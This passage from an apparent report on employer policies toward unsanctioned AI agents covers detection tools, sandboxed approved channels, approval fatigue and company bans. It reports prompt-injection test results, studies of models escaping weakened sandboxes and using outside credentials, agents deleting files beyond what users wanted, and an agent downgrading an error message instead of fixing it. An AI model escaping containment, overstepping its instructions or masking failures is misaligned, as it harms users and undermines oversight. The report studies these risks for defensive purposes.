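Another result in the 2025 edition may matter more to an employer choosing a policy. IBM associates shadow AI with $200,321 in additional breach costs and the adoption of AI tools in general with $193,511. Probably neither number measures a causal effect. If both did, as vendors assume of the first, approving a tool would make almost no difference to the cost of a breach.

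IBM's sample also can't show whether shadow AI makes breaches more likely, because every organization in it had suffered one. The $670,000 figure doesn't compare bans with sanctioned channels either, because an organization could have little shadow AI if it blocks all AI tools, provides good ones, or has employees with no use for AI.

### The claim that approved tools cut unauthorized use by 89%

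According to the TechRadar article that cites Software AG, a health-care system replaced its AI ban with approved tools and saw unauthorized use fall by 89%. If true, this would be close to ideal evidence for a sanctioned channel, because the same organization tried both policies. But the article is an opinion piece by an employee of Resilience, a cyber-insurance company, and it doesn't name the health system, give the period, explain how use was measured or cite a source for the claim. No primary source appears to exist, so the claim is not reliable evidence unless one is found.

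Vendors have published similar success stories. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* describes an unnamed customer whose employees had submitted 446 prompts outside the approved tool. After the customer blocked unwanted platforms and added warnings that appear before a prompt is sent, the number fell to 32 in 30 days. The customer already had an approved tool, so the drop came from adding enforcement, not from replacing a ban with a sanctioned channel. Aona counted the prompts with a browser extension, which would miss anyone who switched to a phone.

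CultureAI reports that a health-care group cut the patient data reaching public AI tools by 92% in one quarter. It credits warnings at the moment of use and says that blocking contributed little. Vaidya, a journalist who covers health-care technology, describes a health system that offers approved tools without penalties, but does not give figures on whether unauthorized use fell.

Aona and CultureAI sell the products they credit for these results, and a vendor has no reason to publicize a customer whose unauthorized use hardly changed, so the published results may not be typical. Both results also cover only the first month or quarter, when a new control is likely to appear most effective.

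Vendors of discovery software benefit from the conclusion that bans merely hide AI use, as well as from high estimates of that use, because employers who believe it have more reason to buy the software than those who assume everyone obeys. Kiteworks sells software for controlling how companies share data, and its *Shadow AI Is Already in Your Organization* calls prohibition without an alternative "a visibility reduction strategy". Canale and Soulis make much the same argument about blocking agents. Kiteworks also asserts that moving to a private phone is the most common response to a ban, but it offers no data for that.

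### How visibility distorts incident counts

An employer could try to avoid all these problems by counting its own incidents before and after a policy change. But a new policy also changes the share of incidents that the employer detects. That share can rise when a ban is replaced, as in the earlier example of a firm that logged more incidents after replacing its paper ban, and fall when a ban is introduced. In this invented example, the same company tries three policies for a year each.

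| Policy | Real incidents | Share detected | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Paper ban | 24 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Sanctioned channel | 12 | 75% | 9 |

Under the paper ban, the number of incidents rises by four, but recorded incidents fall from eight to three because hidden use keeps IT from detecting most of them. The ban therefore appears to be a great success. The sanctioned channel prevents 40% of the incidents that would have happened with no rule, yet it appears to be the worst policy.

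With other numbers, a ban could reduce both real and recorded incidents. But the records look much the same whether it reduces real incidents or only recorded ones. A security manager whose bonus depends on a low count would have a reason to prefer a ban that exists only on paper, and might sincerely believe that it works.

The company can correct its count of incidents if it can estimate what share it detects. One way is to stage harmless test incidents, such as an agent sending a fake customer list to an outside address, without telling the security team. If the team catches three of 20 tests, its detection rate is about 15%, and three recorded incidents suggest that about 20 occurred. This estimate is rough because, with so few tests, the true detection rate could easily be 5% or 35%.

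Another way to estimate the total number of incidents is to compare two independent means of detection, as biologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose software logs reveal six incidents, an anonymous staff survey reveals five, and three appear in both. The logs include three of the five incidents in the survey, or 60%. If they include the same share of all incidents, the total is ten, of which the company knows about eight. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same incidents. For example, an agent on a home computer leaves nothing in the company's logs, and its owner may not admit to it even in an anonymous survey.

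## Technical tests of enforcement and of constrained channels

Engineers can test controls on agents directly, without relying on employees to report their own rule-breaking. They can check whether the software enforcing a ban can distinguish an agent from everything else on a laptop, and whether a sanctioned channel's limits still hold when an agent makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it.

### Allowlists, network blocks and endpoint detection

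A program allowlist names the software that may run on a computer and blocks everything else. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency (2011, last updated 2023), also applies allowlists to scripts and installers. It recommends identifying a program by a fingerprint computed from its contents, its publisher's digital signature, or its location in a folder that users can't alter. It advises against relying on file names, which anyone can change.

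A strict allowlist would stop OpenClaw from starting on the analyst's laptop even if IT had never heard of the program. The allowlist can also log the file name, time and user for each blocked attempt. An enforced ban can therefore improve visibility in one respect, by showing the employer who tried to run an agent.

Allowlists suit office staff better than developers, who need interpreters such as Python and write new scripts every day. If IT approves the interpreter but doesn't check the scripts, a home-made agent can run too, but developers will spend much of the day waiting if IT has to approve every script. In *Windows Defender application control*, the Australian Signals Directorate advises running an allowlist in audit mode first, so IT can see what it would have blocked. CERT NZ, New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, notes that many organizations can get much of an allowlist's protection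 against malware with far less effort from software that detects and blocks malicious activity, but most agents aren't malicious.

A network block, which refuses connections to listed services, can stop staff from opening an AI website in the office, but Canale and Soulis describe several gaps. The block records that a laptop contacted a model provider but not which program did so, and it can't tell an approved application from an unapproved script that uses the same provider. It also misses models that run on the laptop, and it often misses laptops that are away from the office.

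Researchers can infer more from encrypted traffic than a simple filter detects. In one study that Canale and Soulis cite, researchers inferred the topic of 53% of chatbot responses from the pattern of data the chatbots sent. An employer that did this would come close to reading what its staff write.

Endpoint detection runs on the laptop itself, so it can link a connection to a program and a user. Microsoft released a preview of a tool that finds and blocks unapproved agents. At first, the tool covered only OpenClaw, and only on Windows machines enrolled in Microsoft's management service. The block stops "common ways of running" OpenClaw and takes between 15 minutes and eight hours to reach every machine. Microsoft has since extended its Defender security software to discover more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS.

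Blocking an agent can also break other software. OpenClaw and similar agents depend on Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, so the settings described in *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune* restrict it. Microsoft warns that these settings may disrupt legitimate programs and may miss some ways of running an agent.

An employer can therefore enforce a ban fairly well against agents installed on locked-down office laptops. Enforcement is weaker for developers and weakest for anyone with administrator rights. Some of the managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed had seen administrators use unapproved AI. To block cloud agents, the employer still has to cut their connection in the mail system.

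### A detection test on one laptop

In November 2026 Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector, their own open-source tool. It looks for programs connected to known AI services and checks whether they also run commands. It combines these findings with traces of installed tools, their settings and their recent use. Its catalog covers 39 tools and 184 addresses or address ranges of AI services.

The test had three kinds of software:

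- 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted an AI service every few seconds and ran harmless commands in between. They used invalid keys, so no model ever replied.
- 3 AI components that aren't agents on their own, such as an MCP server with no agent attached.
- 9 harmless workloads, including ordinary developer tasks such as installing packages.

Each ran for about half a minute while Agent Detector scanned three times, and the researchers repeated everything five times. They compared Agent Detector with a list of product names and two rules about behaviour. The narrow rule flags an interpreter that holds an encrypted web connection and runs commands, while the broad rule flags any program that does both.

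| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Components detected, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

These are the majority results over the five runs with an ordinary user's rights. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents. The list of product names found none because every test agent was a home-made script. Commercial products are easier to detect, and Agent Detector correctly reported the status of all nine AI tools checked on the same laptop.

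Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector works. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. The researchers had also fixed errors from earlier rounds and then reused the same cases, so five of the 21 agents and harmless workloads were no longer a fair test. Every scan ran within seconds of an agent starting, when the evidence was fresh.

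A test on one workstation can't establish detection or false-alarm rates for a company. No false alarms in nine workloads is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about a third. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of laptops each day, a company with 5,000 laptops would wrongly accuse 50 people a day of running an agent.

Agent Detector performed much worse on an agent that connected only part of the time. Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random moments, and the detector found it 15 times (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). For some AI services, the clue that identified a connection disappeared within five minutes. The detector normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss such a brief clue.

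Suppose the analyst replaces OpenClaw with a home-made script that runs for ten minutes every Monday. An hourly scan has a one-in-six chance of falling within those ten minutes and, at the measured rate, a 38% chance of finding the script if it does, which gives about a 6% chance of detection each week. If each week is independent, the chance of at least one detection over 50 weeks is about 96%. The employer would probably find out eventually, but perhaps long after a leak. Continuous recording would catch more, but it would also collect much more data about staff, and Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

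### Behavioural twins

The two behavioural rules did badly because a program that isn't an agent can behave like one, a problem that better tuning can't fully remove. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they start the same processes and connect in the same pattern, but to different services. One of their agents was a Python script that contacted Anthropic's model service and ran commands. Its twin was the same script, except that it contacted a public index of Python packages.

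Write β(p) for everything a detector can observe about the behaviour of program p, leaving out the names of programs and services. If the detector's verdict f depends only on β, then:

β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b)

By definition, a detector cannot tell an agent from its harmless twin, so it must either miss the agent or flag the twin. How much this matters in practice depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being twins, and on a developer's laptop quite a few do. In the test, both rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. The broad rule also flagged a popular code editor and Windows' own file explorer.

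Canale and Soulis leave open whether a more detailed behavioural detector might do better, for instance by recognizing the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives. They combine behaviour with the identity of the service, which requires someone to maintain a list of AI services. The list goes out of date quickly. An earlier version reported a GitHub Copilot tool that wasn't installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder.

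### One request through a sanctioned channel

An employer can control an approved agent more easily because it can decide in advance what the agent may access. The analyst might ask such an agent to prepare the Monday report and send it to the sales director.

The agent signs in with its own account, not the analyst's. IT can then tell from the records which of them did what, and can suspend the agent without locking the analyst out. The agent's account gives it access to a mailbox that contains only the dozen emails with sales figures. IT had to create this mailbox because Google's permissions can't restrict an agent to one folder in the analyst's mailbox.

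For this task, the agent receives a credential, a digital key that works only for that mailbox and one spreadsheet. The credential expires after an hour, so it is useless to anyone who steals it later. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with none of the analyst's other files. It has tools for reading email, editing the spreadsheet and drafting a message, but none for browsing the web or deleting files.

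When the report is ready, the channel holds the email until the analyst approves it, because nobody can reliably unsend an email. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which actions need approval, in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. How an action is classified depends on whether someone could undo it and how much damage it could do.

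Meanwhile, a log records every action, and a stop button ends the session and cancels the credential.

| Control | Harm it mainly reduces | Cost to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Actions nobody can trace; misuse of the analyst's full access | A wait while IT sets up the account |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Leaks of unrelated files; use of stolen keys | A new request whenever the task needs another source |
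| Isolated workspace | Damage to the laptop and to other systems | Time to move files in and out |
| List of approved tools | Unexpected kinds of action | Manual work where a tool is missing |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Wrong emails, payments and deletions | Seconds for each request, plus waiting if the analyst is away |
| Log | Long investigations and repeated mistakes | Almost no time, but some loss of privacy |
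| Way to stop the agent | Further damage once someone notices a problem | None until someone uses it, then a lost or half-finished task |

The time spent on approvals depends mostly on how often the agent requests them. If each decision takes 20 seconds, approving one email a week takes the analyst about 16 minutes a year. Approving each of 60 steps would take about 16 of the 140 hours the agent saves. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that, in a test with simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task, so a selective system need not request approval often.

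### How well people review an agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to object when a decision seemed worth their attention.

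A better test is how people respond to a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

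These testers had less to lose than an employee would, since they were in a test environment and not working on their own projects. Real users might be more careful, but by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or turned off requests about commands.

Evidence from other researchers is broadly consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate:

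- *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined human reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this, and reviewers also took longer, which doesn't fit a simple story of people clicking without reading.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and file systems. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.
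- Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may be replacing one kind of supervision with another.

Approval can also fail even when the person approving is attentive. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, one simulated attack split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack succeeded every time until the researchers limited the total, after which it never did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly notes that an agent can respect every permission and still do more than the user asked for.

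### Automatic checks

Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model review the agent's actions. Its "auto mode" allows low-risk actions such as reading files. A fast filter screens the rest, and a slower check examines only the actions it flags. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

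Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had faced, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six of the commands that auto mode let through, so human review and auto mode together would have stopped 943.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way. Auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

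The check took little of users' time. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions, which would mean two unnecessary blocks a day for an agent that takes 500 actions. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the real mistakes, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, or more than 40 a day for the same agent.

Anthropic sells the product and ran most of these tests, so it had an interest in a good result. It also reports that, in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious unintended harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

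### Prompt injection and sandbox escapes

Agents have become much harder to hijack with instructions hidden in what they read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection attacks, ten times each, against coding agents in July 2026.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models with auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% |
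| GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Most of Claude's resistance to attacks in this test came from the models themselves, since auto mode could only slightly reduce an attack success rate of 0.09%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut successful attacks by about 70%. The comparison between the two companies is less reliable. The attacks were new to every model tested, but their makers had developed them against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its review feature soon after the test. Finding no successes in 720 attempts also doesn't show that attacks never work, because the attempts repeated only 72 scenarios and real attackers can keep inventing new ones.

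A sandbox limits damage only if it has no gaps and the agent stays inside. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on tests in which the newest Mythos model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The tests were designed to tempt the models, so these percentages don't predict how often an office agent would do the same. But they show that the risk can change more than tenfold between versions of a product, which is a reason for IT to retest an approved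 agent after each major update.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox's rules to the model, giving it a way to report gaps, and using auto mode to check its actions. If a model had reached outside in a third of cases, a 96% reduction would bring that down to about 1.3%.

Sandboxes can have unintended gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests in which a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet. An IT department could make the same mistake, since specialists did.

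A constrained channel is therefore safer than an unconstrained agent, but it can still let dangerous actions through. Suppose 700 people each give an approved agent five tasks a day, and the agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. Over 250 working days, it would make about 88 dangerous attempts. If automatic checks miss 17% of them, about 15 get through.

How much harm those 15 can do depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that can open only a dozen emails can't leak the analyst's salary letters. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) similarly distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access.

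Auto mode has been the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers since August 2026, so an employee's own agent may have the same automatic checks as the company's. If an approved agent is four times as safe in late 2026, as the earlier example assumed, most of the difference has to come from narrower access, isolation and records. An employer that buys a company licence but connects the agent to everything gains few of these advantages.

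### Informing employees instead of blocking agents

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it leaves the agent running. It opens a window that lists the approved and unapproved tools on the machine and links to the company's policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which returns after every scan until the agent is gone. A log records which version of the policy the user acknowledged.

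Canale and Soulis argue that the best control for well-intentioned employees is often to tell them the rule, what they may use instead and whom to ask. A notice also does less harm than a block when the detector is wrong, because the employee loses a few seconds rather than possibly having to stop work. An employer that does want to block agents can use an allowlist or a network filter based on what the detector has found.

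The main objection is that a notice doesn't stop the agent. With hourly scans, an agent could delete a shared folder almost an hour before its user sees any warning, and the user can then tick the box and carry on. Users are also likely to tire of repeated notices, as they do of approval requests. If 95% of people approve a dangerous command after 50 prompts, few will still read the policy after 50 notices. Canale and Soulis mention this risk but haven't measured it or tested whether notices change what users do.

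Their other argument for notices is that blocking leads employees to hide their agent use, but the Danish data suggest that bans also reduce total use.

An employer doesn't have to choose between notices and blocking for everyone at once. A notice is probably enough for someone whose agent can read a few spreadsheets, provided an approved agent is available. Blocking is easier to justify for staff who can change production systems or open every customer's records. An employer can also start with notices and enforce the ban once it knows how often the detector is wrong.

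### Legal limits on monitoring staff

All these ways of detecting and recording agents also monitor people. Canale and Soulis review the law in the European Union and France, which they consider among the strictest. Other countries have different rules.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for collecting personal data. Consent is usually not a valid basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. When a user ticks the box in Agent Detector's notice, this therefore shows only that the employer informed them. A private company would normally rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, a basis that public authorities can't use when performing their official tasks.

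The employer must also collect no more than it needs, tell employees about the collection, and assess the effect on their rights if the risk to them is likely to be high. Canale and Soulis think a company should assume that hourly scans of every laptop require such an assessment. Agent Detector never records prompts or file contents, but its hourly results form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Even a report that lists only machines and tools can identify people, since most laptops have a single user.

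French labour law also prohibits an employer from collecting information about an employee with a device it hasn't told them about beforehand. Companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council (the staff's elected representatives) before introducing a means of monitoring employees' activity. Any restriction of employees' rights must be proportionate to its purpose. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

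Canale and Soulis recommend a first phase in which the detector shows no notices, so that IT can count false alarms before interrupting anyone. In France, the employer would have to tell staff about the detector before switching it on, even for this phase.

A sanctioned channel raises the same issues, perhaps more sharply, because a useful log of the Monday report may contain clients' emails as well as the analyst's instructions. The Hamburg court that allowed staff to use ChatGPT through personal accounts relied on the employer being unable to see what they did, and an employer that logs its channel can't use that defence. It can reduce the intrusion by recording which files the agent opened and which messages it sent, without keeping their full text, and by deleting the records after a fixed period. But an investigator may then be unable to tell exactly what leaked, so the company has to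 decide before the first incident how much detail it needs.

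## Company policies on agents from 2023 to 2026

Employers have tried most of these policies, first on chatbots and then on agents. They usually announce a rule and their reasons for it, but don't report whether use or incidents changed afterwards. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of what worries them than of which policy works.

### Samsung's temporary chatbot ban

*Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the chip division of Samsung Electronics found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive company information to ChatGPT. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes two reported leaks. One employee uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes. At the time, OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train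 its models.

At the start of May, Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company computers, tablets and phones. In a memo, it threatened people who broke the security rules with "disciplinary action up to and including termination of employment" and promised in-house tools for translating and summarizing documents. In a revised memo a few days later, it described the ban as temporary.

Samsung's restrictions on outside AI tools lasted about three years. The company also encouraged staff to use Gauss, its own AI platform, so it had both a ban and a sanctioned channel. On 12 June 2026 it began letting employees in its Device Experience division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). Samsung kept Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems.

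Samsung tested the three services before approving them. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House* reports that 2,500 employees tried them in April and May and answered a survey about which they preferred. This was sensible, because employees elsewhere often say they avoid approved tools because the tools can't do what they need.

On 21 June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all Device Experience staff worldwide would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By August, Samsung's chip designers, who work in the division where engineers leaked data in 2023, were using Claude Code. TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* reports that the agent sped up some work but also made serious mistakes, such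 as downgrading an error message instead of fixing the error.

When Samsung reversed its ban, it said it wanted to let people choose the tools best suited to their work, and its chairman had recently called for faster adoption of AI. Those reasons concern the ban's drawbacks and would apply even if everyone had obeyed it, so the reversal doesn't show that employees had ignored it. Better privacy terms don't fully explain the timing. OpenAI had said shortly before the ban that it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training by default, but Samsung kept its restrictions for another three years.

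The announcements also don't include the information needed to judge the ban, such as how many employees used outside chatbots on their own phones or whether leaks continued. Samsung's experience is good evidence that a large company can replace a ban with approved tools, but not that either policy reduced harm.

### Bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw got its final name at the end of January 2026, and companies were banning it within days. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that by 8 February three Korean technology companies had told employees, including developers, not to use it. The companies were Naver, which runs Korea's main search engine, Kakao, which runs its main messaging app, and Danggeun, a second-hand marketplace also known as Karrot.

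Kakao said it was restricting OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". Seo describes this as a notice to staff. Naver and Danggeun were reportedly blocking access as well. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reports that Danggeun also blocked Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents.

Kakao's rule covers where an agent runs, but not which accounts it connects to. It forbids the analyst from running OpenClaw on a work laptop, but doesn't clearly forbid running it on a home computer and connecting it to a work mailbox. Other Kakao rules may forbid that.

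According to Bizhankook, the companies imposed the bans because they judged that existing security systems couldn't adequately control an agent with access to internal systems. This objection is narrower than saying employees should never use agents, and better controls could resolve it. Some people in the industry already disagreed with the bans. The Asia Business Daily reported praise for OpenClaw's usefulness and quoted the view that "we need to build and test as much as we can".

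Naver banned OpenClaw but continued to use AI from outside suppliers. When Anthropic opened its Seoul office in June, it presented Naver as one of several Korean companies expanding their use of Claude (Edaily). This did not reverse the OpenClaw ban, but classifying Naver only as a company that bans agents would misrepresent its policy.

At about the same time, Meta and other American technology companies barred OpenClaw from company devices because they feared unpredictable behaviour and data leaks, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*, which summarizes a Wired report. One of them, a smaller internet company called Massive, warned staff to keep the agent away from its systems.

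Wired also described a company that saw no need for a new ban because its allowlist already blocked unlisted programs. By contrast, a company that bans agents by name has to notice each new one and write to its staff, and OpenClaw had changed its name twice by the end of January.

### Restrictions at Chinese state bodies

In March 2026, Chinese authorities moved to restrict OpenClaw on office computers at government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several organizations told staff who had already installed it to notify their superiors, so that their machines could be checked and the software possibly removed.

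The instruction to report existing installations could reduce use and also give employers a list of machines to inspect, which a ban on new installations would not. The list's completeness depends on what people expect to happen to them if they report. No promise of leniency appears in the accounts of the Chinese notices, though the example of the American bank regulators suggests that one would help.

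Reports differ on how strict the restrictions were. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, described warnings against installing OpenClaw, while Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* called the same measures a ban. Reuters also reported that several local governments in technology and manufacturing centres were promoting OpenClaw, so staff may have received conflicting signals.

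China's government restricted OpenClaw in its own offices and advised other users on how to reduce the risk, but didn't try to ban the agent nationwide. A vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published security guidelines for OpenClaw, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. An employer could similarly forbid OpenClaw in payroll while letting a research team try it.

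### Companies that made room for OpenClaw

Some companies wanted to learn about OpenClaw without letting it near their data. Wired's examples included:

- Valere, a software company, which gave a research team 60 days to investigate OpenClaw after first banning it.
- Massive, which tested the agent in isolation after warning its staff.
- A company that set aside a separate machine, with no connection to its own systems, for people who wanted to experiment.

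These arrangements limit the damage from an accident, but they also prevent most of the useful work. On a disconnected machine, the analyst's OpenClaw couldn't read the dozen emails or open the spreadsheet, so it couldn't produce the Monday report. Employees can use the machine to learn what agents can do, but it doesn't replace the analyst's own agent and is unlikely to draw many people away from unsanctioned use.

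Suppliers soon offered versions of OpenClaw that companies could use for real work. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched its version, NemoClaw, in March. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that every company now needed a plan for OpenClaw. He has a financial interest in this view because Nvidia profits when companies run more AI.

According to Adversa AI, a security company, NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox that blocks whatever the company hasn't allowed. A separate program enforces the company's rules, so a hijacked agent can't switch them off. Only local models process sensitive data. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes competing products, including a business version of Perplexity's agent and Project SnowWork, an office agent from the data company Snowflake. None of these launches shows how many employees gave up their own agents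 to use the new product.

Meta built its own alternative to OpenClaw. In *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann describes an engineer using a similar in-house agent tool in March, weeks after reports that Meta had barred OpenClaw. The Peak's *AI agents are already clocking in to work*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta's employees were building their own agents and message boards where the agents could communicate. Meta also considered employees' use of AI in their performance reviews.

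Meta therefore did much more than permit agents. Employees who would have been content without one now had a reason to use one, and similar encouragement raised chatbot use in Denmark. The engineer's use of the in-house tool still led to a security incident that exposed sensitive data to other employees. This shows that an employer can't treat an agent as safe just because its own engineers built it, though a single incident can't show whether Meta's tool was more or less dangerous than OpenClaw would have been.

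### How many employees use approved agents

Samsung and LG CNS, a Korean IT services company, are giving employees approved AI that includes or supports agents. Edaily reports that LG CNS is introducing Claude to thousands of employees in phases, for developing software and building technical solutions for customers. Samsung's programme covers its whole Korean workforce and others.

Both figures measure access to the tools rather than use. The difference can be large, as it was for Danish workers who had a company chatbot but no training or encouragement to use it.

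OpenAI has published growth rates that appear to be evidence of use. The number of weekly Codex users in Korea rose by nearly 800% between February and June 2026. Yang reports in *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* that ChatGPT Enterprise had about 28 times as many users at Korean companies and institutions at the end of August as a year earlier.

OpenAI declined to give the underlying numbers. A 28-fold increase could mean growth from 1,000 users to 28,000 or from 20,000 to 560,000. A few large customers could account for most of it, and OpenAI calls Samsung's deployment one of its largest. Samsung said it couldn't confirm information about its customers.

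An employer can't tell from even a reliable count of approved users whether the approved agent has reduced risk. Some of those users may have switched from unsanctioned agents, some may be new to agents, and some may use both. If 1,000 people start using an approved agent and 800 of them give up their own, the employer has probably become safer. If only 50 do, the approved agent has mostly added to total agent use. An employer could find out by surveying employees anonymously, before and after the launch, about which agents they use for work.

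### Official guidance on agents

Governments have mostly given advice on how to use agents and left employers to decide whether to allow them. In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the most detailed example, *Case Study* (2026), which applies its general rules for agents to OpenClaw. *Case Study* concludes that "the aim is not to avoid them" but to use agents with limits, safeguards and someone accountable.

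The guidance would rule out the analyst's setup. It advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work device that holds sensitive data, letting it reuse a person's own credentials, or giving it unrestricted access to files. It also advises against using the open-source version in critical systems or systems that handle sensitive data. A company whose mailboxes contain contracts and salary letters could follow this advice by banning the open-source version and offering a more restricted alternative.

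Much of the guidance matches the sanctioned channel described earlier, with its separate identity, narrow access and human approval. It adds several measures that are easy to overlook:

- The agent shouldn't be able to change its own safeguards. A separate system should control the stop button, the log and the limits on outside connections.
- The agent shouldn't hold real passwords or keys. It sends a request with a placeholder, and another service inserts the real credential.
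- IT should test the limits by asking the agent to break them, for example by telling it to open a file it isn't supposed to reach.
- IT should be ready to rebuild the agent's whole environment after an attack, because harmful instructions can survive a restart in the agent's memory.
- Someone should change where OpenClaw stores its logs, since the default folder is emptied whenever the computer restarts.

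The last of these is important for visibility because an employer that discovers an unsanctioned OpenClaw agent a week after a leak may find that the logs are already gone, even if the agent's saved conversations remain.

IMDA recommends different levels of protection for personal experiments, internal business use and services for customers. It also advises companies to build approval requirements for risky actions into the system itself, because an agent can lose or bypass an instruction in its prompt. This advice is more useful than a general call for human oversight because an IT department can check whether a technical block works.

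IMDA drew on the experience of Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Some of those companies sell AI products, and IMDA doesn't report a comparison of incidents with and without its measures. The advice is probably sound, because most of it limits what a failed agent can reach. But a small company may not be able to afford all of it, and the guidance doesn't rank the measures by how much harm each prevents.

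### MIT's advice against outright bans

The best-known advice to employers comes from researchers at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), including Nick van der Meulen and Barbara Wixom. They claimed in MIT Sloan Management Review that bans won't work. According to MIT Sloan's *What leaders should know about 'bring your own AI'*, they based this claim on interviews and discussions with members of the center's Data Board, a group of leaders from organizations that take part in its research.

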